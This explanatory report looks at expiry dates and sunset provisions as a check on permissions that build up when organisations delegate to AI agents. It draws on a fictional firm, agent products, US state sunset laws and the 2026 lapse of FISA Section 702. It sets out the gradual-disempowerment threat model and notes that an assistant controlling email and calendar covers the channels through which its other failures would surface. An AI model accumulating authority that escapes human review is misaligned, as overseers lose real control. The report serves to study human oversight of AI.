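# Expiring grants and sunset provisions as a remedy for accumulated delegation to AI

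## How small grants to AI add up, and what an expiry date changes

An expiring grant is a permission to decide or act that ends on a set date, or when a set event happens, unless the person who gave it renews it. The legislative version is a sunset provision, a clause that ends a law, an agency or a power on a certain day unless the legislature votes to keep it. Expiry dates could also help now that people and organisations hand decisions to AI systems one small permission at a time, since these permissions usually stay in force until somebody removes them.

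Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a standard summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A grant is a single act by which a principal gives a person or a piece of software authority to decide or act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome.

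### One firm, five permissions

An imaginary firm of fourteen people rents out and repairs café equipment. In January the owner connects an AI assistant to the company calendar so it can find meeting times. In May the assistant starts drafting email replies for a person to send. After a few weeks of sending the drafts unchanged, the owner lets it send routine replies by itself. In November the office manager goes on leave for three months, and the owner allows the assistant to buy parts and supplies at up to $200 an order. The manager comes back in February, but nobody switches the purchasing off, because it works.

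The next June, the head of the workshop lets the assistant renew supplier contracts whenever the price has risen by less than 5%. In December, ninety people apply for one job. Nobody has time to read all the applications, so the office manager asks the assistant to screen them and pass on the best ten.

All five are standing grants, meaning that each stays in force until someone withdraws it. Each was small and had a decent reason, and three different people made them. After two years, the assistant holds accumulated delegation, the total authority that builds up from many separate minor grants. Nobody at the firm ever looked at all five together and approved letting one system decide who gets a meeting with the owner, what customers hear from the firm, where the firm buys, and which applicants a person ever sees.

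The grants also interact. Suppose the assistant renews a contract on poor terms and a rival supplier writes in with a better offer. The assistant answers the email, and it also handles any request for a meeting because it keeps the calendar. An applicant who thinks the screening went wrong would reach the owner through the same two channels. So the permissions that looked most harmless, calendar and email, cover the ways the owner might have learned that another grant was going badly.

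The size of a grant is also a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues separate tasks by how reversible they are, and want tighter controls on irreversible ones, such as sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. At the firm, the step from drafting to sending saved the owner one click per message and probably felt like the smallest change of the two years.

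If each grant had an end date, the purchasing permission might run until the manager's return in February. It would then lapse unless someone deliberately renewed it. Since the original reason for the grant had gone by then, whoever renewed it would have to find a new one.

Whether an owner can let an AI's authority lapse depends on what happens to the work afterwards. If the AI was purchasing parts, the manager can go back to ordering them. If it was screening job applicants, the owner is left with ninety unread applications and a vacancy. An owner in that position will renew the authority however badly the AI has screened, so an expiry date without a workable fallback gives the owner no real choice.

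If the five grants expire in five different months, the owner faces five small decisions, one at a time, and can say yes to each for the same decent reasons as before. Expiry prompts the owner to reconsider how much they have delegated in total only if somebody presents all the grants for review together, which this report calls bundled renewal.

### Why the total matters

How one small firm runs its office is mostly its own business. The wider worry is that a great many organisations are making similar grants to AI at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way without any AI system seizing power.

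*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions such as businesses and states serve people, to the extent that they do, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people. A business needs workers and a state needs taxpayers, which keeps both from drifting too far from what those people want. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply weakens both kinds of influence. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in another, since companies with growing economic power can use it to shape policy and public opinion.

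Competition pushes firms to delegate, because those that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that let AI systems decide. Kulveit and colleagues mention hiring and the choice of suppliers among the decisions that businesses might hand over, and the café-equipment firm has more or less reached that point. Kulveit and colleagues also hold that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend is "not sufficient" to stop the process. For example, the firm's assistant may carry out all five jobs exactly as instructed, and the owner still ends up deciding much less than two years earlier.

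Not everyone accepts this forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects to what they leave out and notes that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will be uninterrupted. The objection is relevant to how far the process would go, but it matters less for the firm, because even an assistant that never improved again could keep its five permissions indefinitely.

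If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, their argument also raises problems for expiry dates. A firm that stops to reconsider its grants spends time that a less careful competitor doesn't. They also expect firms to invest less in human skills once a task looks likely to go to AI, so the longer a grant runs, the harder it is to return the work to people. After three years of automatic screening, the firm may have nobody who is good at reading applications. That suggests setting the first end date early, while people can still take the work back.

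### Agents with access to accounts

The firm is made up, but products now on sale could hold most of its grants. OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, that can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keep working after the user closes the chat. In December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents them as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities". In one example, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

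That approval is a one-off grant, while the permission to keep watching is a standing one. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, uses the phrase "standing assignment" for a Dot that monitors someone's internet bill.

OpenAI still requires users to approve each purchase an AI agent makes, through a security check described in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). But the company expects this to change. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) quotes its expectation that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits such as a spending cap, a category of goods or a time period. A time period would make the permission an expiring grant, but if the only limit is a spending cap, the permission could last for years.

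Earlier products were noticeably different. OpenAI trained Operator, its January 2025 agent, to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse banking transactions and decisions on job applications (ITPro, *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*).

When a user connects apps to ChatGPT, the approval prompt can offer a choice between one-off and standing authority. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Allow once" covers the current action, while "Always allow", where the prompt includes it, covers supported future actions without asking again. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. Its description of the option mentions no end date.

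Changing one of these permissions also leaves the app connected and the access to the outside account in place, so a user who wants to end the whole arrangement must withdraw two grants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page advises users to "regularly review and manage app permissions", which is sensible, but users still have to decide when to do this, remember to do it, and do the work themselves.

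Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (2026) studies agents that work inside a person's account and use privileges the account holder already has. It defines the holder's right to appoint such an agent by four properties: the user can revoke the authority, the agent acts as the user's representative and not as a new owner, the agent cannot exceed the user's own permissions, and the right concerns only how the user exercises existing privileges. None of these properties limits how long the authority lasts, so the grant stands until the user revokes it.

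### Expiry for human agents

Putting an end date on somebody's authority is an old idea. Under the common law, an agent appointed without a stated term keeps their authority only for a reasonable time. USLegal, a legal reference site, lists what courts weigh in setting that time, including the nature of the act, the formality of the authorisation and how likely the principal's purposes are to change. In *Cocquyt v. Shower*, a 1920 Colorado case, the court found that a land agent's authority had already expired because the parties could not have had in mind an agency lasting past the planting of the 1917 crops. Section 212(b) of Delaware's corporation law sets a default limit of three years for shareholder proxies. A shareholder can appoint someone else to vote their shares, but nobody may vote or act on the proxy more than three years after its date "unless the proxy provides for a longer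 period". FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, sets a shorter limit in Rule 3260, *Discretionary Accounts*. A customer who orders a definite amount of a specified security can let the broker choose the price and time, but this discretion expires at the end of the same business day unless the customer extends it with a specific written instruction, signed and dated. There is an exception for certain orders in institutional accounts.

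In all three cases the law ends the agent's authority when the principal forgot, or never thought, to write down when it should end. Software permissions don't end this way unless someone builds that in. No court asks what the café-equipment firm's owner intended when the office manager went on leave, and the purchasing permission stays on. Human agents also retire, change jobs and die, which ends old grants without anyone planning it.

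FINRA's rule also allows a broker to hold much wider discretion over a customer's account indefinitely, but only with prior written authorisation to a named individual and the firm's written acceptance of the account. The firm must then approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review all such accounts "at frequent intervals" for excessive trading. Broad, formal permission can therefore continue under supervision, while the narrow, informal kind expires overnight. The assistant at the imaginary firm has broad authority that was granted informally, with neither supervision nor an expiry date.

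### Two questions about every grant

The two halves of the broker rule address separate questions that people often confuse. The first is what happens if nobody acts. Under default expiry the authority ends, and under a standing grant it continues. The second is whether anybody examines the grant, which means looking at how the holder has used the authority and being open to a different decision. Periodic review schedules an examination but lets the authority continue if nobody acts, so it addresses only the second question.

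| | Somebody examines the grant | Nobody examines the grant |
|---|---|---|
| **If nobody acts, authority continues** | A broker's standing discretion over an account, which the firm reviews at frequent intervals (FINRA) | An "Always allow" permission that a user sets once and forgets |
| **If nobody acts, authority ends** | A US state agency under a sunset law, where legislators study its work before voting to renew it | A permission with a yearly end date that a script renews automatically each December |

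In the bottom right-hand corner, the permission formally expires every year, but the script renews it, so it is in effect a standing grant. An agency relationship between people can also continue by default. According to USLegal, if both parties to a one-year agency carry on after the year ends, a court will presume that they meant to extend it for another year. A person can produce much the same result by pressing "renew" without reading anything. This is routine renewal, meaning renewal without any examination that could have led to a different result.

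Giving people information does not ensure that they examine it. Under an exception in FINRA's rule, a customer's silence counts as consent to some bulk exchanges of money market funds, such as those that follow a fund merger. The broker must send a letter comparing the two funds and their fees, then wait at least 30 days. The letter gives the customer the information needed to evaluate the exchange, but the exchange can go ahead even if the customer never opens it.

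Expiring grants are hard to judge from the outside. The renewal rate, the share of expiring grants that principals renew, doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them. A rate of 100% could mean that principals checked every grant and found nothing wrong, or that they never looked. A low rate is also ambiguous, since some grants lapse because somebody was on holiday. Better evidence would be a record of what principals looked at before renewing, or renewed grants with narrower terms than before.

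## Sunset laws for government agencies and regulations

US state legislatures have put expiry dates on government agencies since 1976, the longest record of any use of default expiry. A legislature that sets up licensing boards one at a time delegates through small standing grants, much as the café-equipment firm did.

### From Colorado to 36 states

The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "Tenure of Statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011), the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, refined the idea after struggling to reform the state's regulators, and renamed it "sunset". Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976.

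That same year Common Cause's founding chairman, John Gardner, presented ten principles for sunset laws to a US Senate subcommittee. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982) reprints them. The first was default expiry on a fixed date. Gardner also wanted legislatures to start gradually, to have competent studies in hand before a committee took up an agency, and to review agencies in the same policy area at the same time, which comes close to bundled renewal.

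Sunset laws spread very fast among the states. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994) lists four states that adopted them in 1976, nineteen more in 1977, and a total of 36 by the end of 1981. The US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a federal version in October 1978, but it never became law, and Congress has mostly reserved expiry dates for particular measures such as tax cuts and surveillance powers.

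By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped running sunset programmes. A survey quoted by the Congressional Research Service attributes this to the cost and time of reviews, lobbying by interest groups, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Later counts of active programmes vary with the definition of a sunset law. A 2001 survey found 16 states still running one, and a tabulation of 2009 data found 24.

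North Carolina, by contrast, gave up automatic expiry when it threatened powerful professions. In 1981 its sunset commission made recommendations about the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions lobbied hard against them. Legislators took away the commission's staff and replaced automatic expiry with a duty to review certain boards periodically.

Daniels also reports two earlier studies. One found that states with less professional legislatures were more likely to adopt sunset laws, probably because they needed the most help supervising their agencies. But the other found that the states that gave up on these laws, except Illinois, had legislatures too weak for the work, with part-time members and few expert staff. A business owner who puts end dates on an AI assistant's permissions because they lack the time to supervise it could have the same problem, since renewals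 take time too.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas has one of the most active programmes. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that state law gives an agency an end date, typically twelve years away. The commission has twelve members, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, and a permanent staff does most of the investigating. For an agency whose date falls in 2027, the review goes like this:

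1. In September 2025 the agency submits a self-evaluation report, which covers its mission, its programmes, its performance data and any problems it sees.
2. Staff check that report, take confidential comments from the public, and publish a report of their own with recommendations. They start by asking whether Texas still needs the agency at all.
3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency replies and anyone may testify.
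4. At a second meeting the commission votes on what to recommend. Its report reaches the legislature in February 2027.
5. A sunset bill for the agency goes through both houses like any other bill, and legislators can change it freely. If no bill becomes law, the agency ends, though it may have up to a year to wind up its business.

In every review, the staff work through sixteen standard questions, one of which is now whether the agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them, and how they affect its work. A Texas agency that has made many small grants of authority to AI will therefore face a question about all of them at once, although twelve years between reviews is a very long time for software.

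The Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews* web page. The legislature abolished the agency or programme after 42 of those reviews (7%) and consolidated it after another 54 (9%), so it continued separately after roughly five reviews in six. Because the figure counts reviews, an agency reviewed three times would count three times, and its chance of being abolished at some point would be higher than 7%.

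The commission's totals don't include the number of agencies that continued with changes, but other figures suggest that reform is far more common than abolition. Since 2001, the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommendations for new law. The latest round covered about a dozen bodies and produced 100 changes to state law and 106 management directives, which the commission can issue to agencies without new legislation.

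Even the meaning of "abolished" is unclear. The commission claimed 58 abolitions in its 2009 guide but claims only 42 now. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, once counted 78 dissolved agencies, of which 37 had closed completely and 41 had passed their work to another agency. The commission probably used to count some of those transfers as abolitions.

The Texas Lottery Commission is an example of a transfer. Reviewers found that it often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass either of the two sunset bills for it, so the agency ended on 1 September. But a separate law moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the state's licensing department, so people could still buy tickets. That law also gave the lottery a new end date of September 2029. The legislature could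 let the agency lapse because another department was ready to take over the work.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) notes that nine of the twelve Texas entities in the 2024–25 review round were not subject to abolition. They included four river authorities, which the commission still directed to improve their planning and contracting. The same staff review both the entities that expire unless renewed and those that do not, and they find problems in both groups.

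Sunset bills also give everyone with an interest in an agency a chance to add provisions, because the agency needs the bill to continue. The Texas Public Policy Foundation complains that special interests have used the process to enlarge government. Any expiring grant could be renewed on broader terms, and a renewal rate wouldn't show that the terms had changed.

### How often agencies ended

Common Cause surveyed all 35 states that had sunset laws in 1981. By then the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. They ended almost one in five, modified one in three, and recreated just under half with little or no change. One state renewed all of the very large number of agencies it reviewed unchanged, and excluding it raises the modified share to almost half. Common Cause had campaigned for these laws and wanted to show that they worked, but Stephens openly describes the failures.

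Alabama's sunset reviews were the worst. Its House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977, less than a minute each, and did much the same in 1978. The law required a decision on every agency but gave no one the means to examine them. In Mississippi, legislators scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still functioning. Closing the other fifteen would raise the number of terminations but change little in practice, although dormant legal powers are worth removing.

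Proper reviews took a median of 500 staff hours per agency, and half of the states complained about the time. Tennessee dealt with this by matching the effort to the agency, allotting 6,000 hours to its department of mental health and fewer than 50 to four small agricultural boards. The same approach would suit AI permissions, since a firm can't spend days each year deciding whether its assistant should read the calendar.

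Sunset laws in principle require an agency to make the case for its own survival. McNeely (1994) points out in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* that killing a bill is much easier than passing one. This normally helps an agency and its allies, who only need to block reform, but under a sunset law they need a bill to pass. However, almost half of the states told Common Cause that they lacked good information on how agencies performed or what they were worth. Without that information, reviewers who want to close an agency will struggle to show that nobody would miss it, and much of the burden of proof shifts back to them.

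The people who attend public hearings don't help much either. In 70% of the states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the states said they heard only from the licensed professionals whose board was under review. Those professionals know the most about the board, but many benefit from keeping it.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), a more recent survey, collects the results of 505 reviews in eleven states. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws reviewed, or 21%. But Ohio accounts for 79 of those, because it reviews unusually many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none.

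| Source | Reviews covered | Share ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stephens | Nearly 1,500 in 35 states, 1976–81 | Almost 20% |
| McNeely, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures | All states, 1976–89 | About 13% |
| Baugus and Bose | 505 in 11 states, 2005–14 | 21%, or 11% without Ohio |
| Sunset Advisory Commission | 603 in Texas, 1977–2025 | 7%, plus 9% consolidated |

These surveys use different definitions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, apart from Ohio, legislatures have renewed at least four agencies in five. Baugus and Bose looked at fifteen individual outcomes from several states, a sample they call nonscientific. Seven were renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five were renewals without them, two were abolitions and one was a deferral. In that sample and Common Cause's larger one, roughly a third to a half of reviews left the agency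 more or less unchanged, though some of those agencies were presumably working well.

### Expiry as a bargaining tool

Baugus and Bose tried to explain why legislatures use sunset laws when so few agencies close. They began with the cynical hypothesis that legislators threaten to end a board to collect donations and favours from the profession it regulates. They found some opportunity for this, but not enough to explain the laws. They favour the explanation that sunset laws strengthen the legislature in its bargaining with the governor.

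A legislature creates an agency, but the executive branch runs it, and over time the agency drifts towards what the governor wants. The legislature could cut the agency's budget, but the agency usually sits inside a large department, and threatening the whole department's budget over one agency isn't credible. Most state legislatures are also part-time, while the governor works year-round and knows more.

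An expiry date changes what happens when a legislature and a governor disagree about an agency. Suppose the agency inspects 100 farms a year. The governor wants to keep that number and the legislature wants 60. Under a standing grant, the legislature has to pass a new law to reduce inspections, and if the governor vetoes it, the agency continues to inspect 100 farms. Under a sunset law, vetoing the renewal bill ends all inspections, so a governor who thinks 60 is better than none will sign a bill for 60. The statistics then count the agency as renewed, even though the expiry date led to fewer inspections.

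The threat has to be believable. If the legislature would hate to lose the inspections as much as the governor would, the governor can ignore the threat. Baugus and Bose think legislatures end enough boards to be taken seriously, and point out that Texas once let its dental board lapse when the board failed to reach a compromise. They quote a Texas senator, Carl Parker, who said legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency "unless your vote is essential to their continued operation".

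Evidence about agencies' behaviour gives this some support. A third of the states in the Common Cause survey had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review began. Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found that states with sunset programmes spent less while providing more services, apparently because legislators supervised officials more closely rather than closed agencies. But this finding depends on statistical adjustment. In Waller's unadjusted comparison, states with sunset laws spent only slightly less than the others, and the difference could have been due to chance.

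The bargaining theory is less reassuring when applied to AI grants. Agencies fix problems before a review because their staff want to keep their jobs and powers. When a firm's permission to an AI assistant comes up for renewal, the party with something to lose is the supplier, or perhaps the department that relies on the assistant. A big customer might use the renewal to get better terms from the supplier, but the owner of a fourteen-person firm probably wouldn't be able to.

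### Did sunset laws make states richer?

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make the most ambitious claim for sunset laws in "An Iridescent Sunset", a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* that uses about 60 years of state data, starting in 1963. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years.

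Their main method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in income in states that adopted a sunset law and subtracts the change over the same years in states that hadn't. If income rose by $6,000 in the first group and $4,000 in the second, the law's estimated effect would be $2,000. This works only if incomes in the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the law, after adjusting for measurable differences between the states.

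A gain of 27% in ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Income per head in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so sunset laws would have had to more than double the growth rate. The gains also taper off after about five years. If most of the 27% arrived before then, the extra growth would have been close to 5 points a year. Reviews of boards of cosmetologists and cemetery brokers seem very unlikely to have had so large an effect.

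The estimate isn't stable either. The abstract accompanying the data, Quandt and Jones's *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026), gives a rise of 59.8%, or $14,000, while the Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60%. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws, but the summary reports that some groups of adopting states show small or even negative effects, and that the average effect became "meaningfully smaller" when Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match.

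Oil might explain part of the pattern. The early adopters included Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, and the states that had not adopted by 1981 included Michigan, Ohio and New York. Oil prices shot up in 1979 and collapsed in 1986. This price swing would make the adopters look richer for a few years after their sunset laws, and then the advantage would fade, roughly as Jones and Quandt found. Whether or not oil is the cause, the two groups of states differed in many ways besides sunset laws in those years.

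Jones and Quandt also tried a stricter method, synthetic control, which compares one adopting state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier history. Only Tennessee gave a robust result, of about $3,000 per person. That is more believable than $9,000, but it comes from only one state, and it would also include the effect of anything else that went unusually well in Tennessee after 1991. I would not use the 27% figure as an estimate.

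### A backlog, then routine

Jones and Quandt's explanation of why terminations taper off is more useful than their headline number. They suggest that the first rounds of review remove dead or low-value agencies that have built up over years of inattention. After that, there are fewer such agencies to find, the surviving ones learn how to get through a review, and the process becomes routine.

The closure figures fit this quite well. Daniels counts 271 terminated agencies after the first six years and 325 by January 1989, an increase of only about 54 over the next seven years. In the Common Cause survey, the share of reviewed agencies that were terminated fell from 25% in 1977 to 17% in 1981, although the 1977 figure covers just 44 agencies.

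The closure rate may also have fallen because later reviews covered agencies that were harder to close, even if the reviewers stayed just as alert. Common Cause had advised states to begin with small regulatory boards, which are the easiest to close, and to move on to bigger agencies later. A state is very unlikely to abolish its health department, for example.

Some states' laws allow an expiring grant to become a standing one. In Colorado, a new advisory committee lasts for at most ten years unless the legislature continues it. Once the committee has passed its first sunset date, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, legislators may continue it indefinitely without setting another date.

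If the backlog explanation is right, a first round of expiry would be well worth having at the café-equipment firm, because it would remove the purchasing permission that outlived the manager's leave. By the fifth round, there might be nothing left to remove, and the owner would be renewing grants out of habit. The firm will also keep making new grants, which expiry does not slow. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones. Twelve states have added a "sunrise review", which requires anyone who wants a new regulatory board to justify it first, usually with a cost-benefit analysis.

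### Rules that expire in bulk

Putting expiry dates on rules creates much more work for reviewers than putting them on agencies, because there are hundreds of agencies but their rules run to thousands of pages.

According to the Cicero Institute, a new administrative rule in Tennessee expires within a year unless the legislature renews it, so each rule starts with a kind of probation period. Legislators review only one year's rules at a time, while the officials who wrote them are still around to answer questions. Committees hear from the agencies, and the legislature then usually renews the year's rules together in one bill. Any real examination has to happen in the committees, because the legislature votes on the whole batch at once.

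Other states leave the review to the agencies. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* describes an arrangement in which a regulation expires after seven years unless the agency reviews it and files a letter saying it will amend or keep the regulation. The agency has the expertise to do this, but it also wrote the regulation and can renew its own authority with a single letter.

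Idaho went furthest, with an administrative code that expires in full every year. For a long time the legislature renewed it with one bill at the end of the session. In April 2019 the two chambers disagreed over how to approve rules and adjourned without passing the bill. More than 8,000 pages of rules were then due to expire on 1 July, even though the legislature had not reviewed and rejected them.

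Governor Brad Little's administration then had less than three months to sort through the code. State agencies reissued most of it as temporary rules and let some chapters go, and the governor treated the lapse as a chance to cut regulation. Some reconsideration did take place, but the executive did it and chose which rules came back. In Idaho in 2019, expiry gave the governor power over the legislature, because only the governor's side had the staff to deal with a lapse on that scale. Baugus and Bose, by contrast, see expiry as a way for legislatures to gain power over governors.

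The British government tried something similar with the EU law that the UK had kept after Brexit. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have ended most of it automatically at the end of 2023, except for laws that ministers acted to save. Civil servants first had to find out what those laws were. The government's public list held about 2,400 in mid-2022 and had roughly doubled by the following spring. Some of the laws dealt with food safety, workers' rights and the environment, where an accidental lapse could have done harm.

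In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dropped the plan. She said departments were concentrating on which laws to preserve, to avoid legal risk, at the expense of meaningful reform. Their approach was sensible, since officials had only fifteen months to deal with thousands of laws, but it would have produced routine renewal on a huge scale. The final Act listed about 600 laws to end, many of them obsolete, and left the rest in force unless ministers chose to change them.

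## Section 702, a surveillance power that expired while the surveillance continued

Many of the agencies that US states closed under sunset laws were small boards, and few people missed them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a much harder test of default expiry. It let US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American companies without a court order for each person, and the government considers it one of its most valuable powers. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the agencies are still legally collecting these communications under a permission that a court gave them three months earlier.

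### From a secret programme to a yearly permission

Congress passed FISA in 1978 and created a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration began collecting communications in bulk without going to that court. The programme became public in 2005, and the administration then asked for the court's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court let the government choose its own targets within set limits in January 2007, but in May it insisted on approving each one. The administration complained that this took too many resources and left a gap in its intelligence. Congress responded in August with the Protect America Act, which lasted only 180 days, and in July 2008 it passed a longer-lasting law that contained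 Section 702.

Both laws had end dates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, explains in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) that the purpose was to make Congress periodically decide whether to reauthorise the power. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, adds that legislators often overreact to security disasters, and that an end date allows for that possibility.

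Section 702 worked through a chain of grants. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote certifications that set the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the collected data. If the court approved a certification, the agencies could collect under it for up to a year. They picked the individual targets themselves and ordered phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications. The targets had to be foreigners believed to be outside the United States.

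The agencies also collected messages from Americans who were in touch with a target. The FBI could search its share of the data for a particular American without a warrant, and most of the argument over renewal has been about these searches.

### What each renewal changed

The main renewals were very different from one another.

| Renewal | What changed | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Nothing major | End of 2017 |
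| January 2018 | Rules for searching the data, some limits on FBI searches, and a near-ban on collecting messages that only mention a target | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Only the date, as part of the yearly defence bill | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Much stricter rules for FBI searches and a complete ban on collecting messages that only mention a target, but also wider powers of collection | 20 April 2026 |
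| 18 April 2026 | The date, with matching changes to the transition rules | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | Only the date | 12 June 2026 |

Only the 2018 and 2024 renewals look like real reconsideration. In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching the collected data for information about an American. It barred political appointees from approving these searches and told the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days. It also banned searches aimed solely at finding evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet a legal duty to produce evidence in court.

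The same law also expanded collection, although it came out of the most thorough review in the power's history and tightened the limits on searching the data. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress added international drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies could collect intelligence. Communications companies already had to help with collection, and Congress extended that duty to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, though it exempted places such as homes and restaurants.

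### FBI searches before and after 2024

Official counts of searches for Americans fell steeply, but mostly before the 2024 law. The figures below come from ODNI, from an official sheet called *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and from two news sites, The Record (2021 searches) and SC Media (2022 targets).

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Search terms for Americans at three other agencies | Foreign targets |
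|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 349,823 |

The official sheet, which the government issued while Congress was debating renewal, lists a 94% drop in searches between 2022 and 2025 among the FBI's improvements since the 2024 law. More than half of that drop had happened by 2023, and the fall in 2024 also seems to have begun before the law passed. The FBI's counting year starts in December, so nearly five months had passed when the president signed the law on 20 April. At the average rate for 2023, the FBI would have run about 22,000 searches in those months, but it counted only 5,518 in the whole year.

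A senior FBI official credited the bureau's own reforms for the 2023 decline, according to SC Media. The FBI also introduced its accountability procedures for improper searches in 2023, and Congress wrote them into law the following year. In April 2017, the National Security Agency (NSA) likewise stopped collecting messages that only mention a target, and Congress restricted the practice nine months later.

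The end date may still have helped. The FBI knew in 2023 that Section 702 would expire that December, so it had good reason to improve its record first, much as state agencies did before their sunset reviews. But public alarm over revelations of misuse would have put pressure on the bureau even without a deadline, and by far the largest fall in searches came in 2022, when the deadline was at least a year away.

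By contrast, the other agencies (the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center) together roughly doubled the number of terms they used or approved for searching the content of Americans' communications between 2023 and 2024. Congress had aimed its new search rules mainly at the FBI. By 2025 these three agencies had slightly more search terms than the FBI, and the number of foreign targets had risen by 30% in two years. A legislator who checked only the FBI's figures would think that use of the power was shrinking.

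### How the power lapsed in 2026

The 2026 renewal began with a revolt in the House of Representatives. President Trump signed a ten-day extension on 18 April (Kim, 2026, *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*). The Senate then blocked a three-year renewal that the House had passed, and Congress extended the deadline again, to 12 June.

*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) describes movement by late May towards a compromise, a three-year extension with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. In early June, Trump picked Bill Pulte to be acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and was known for using that job to attack the president's perceived enemies. Even Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice.

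On 5 June the Senate voted against taking up a long-term renewal. On 11 June the House voted on an extension to 2 July, under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The bill fell short of even a simple majority, failing by 198 votes to 218, according to NOTUS's *House Fails to Pass Short-Term FISA Extension as Pulte Fight Drags On*. The House then left Washington, and the repeal took effect the next day. The power had lapsed only once before, for a few hours in April 2024.

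In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. But the immediate cause was the appointment, which was unrelated to how the FBI searched its data.

That was still worth reconsidering. A principal may trust one agent with a power but not the next, and if Section 702 had been a standing grant, Pulte would have taken charge of it without any vote in Congress. Similarly, when a company replaces the model behind an AI assistant, the new model usually inherits the permissions the user gave the old one. A user could avoid this by making those permissions expire when the model changes.

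### Why the collection continued

The lapse did not stop the surveillance because Congress had written a transition clause into the 2008 law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how it works:

1. In March 2026, about a month before the end date then in force, the court approved surveillance under Section 702 for another year. The government has not published the order, but lawmakers and their aides have confirmed it.
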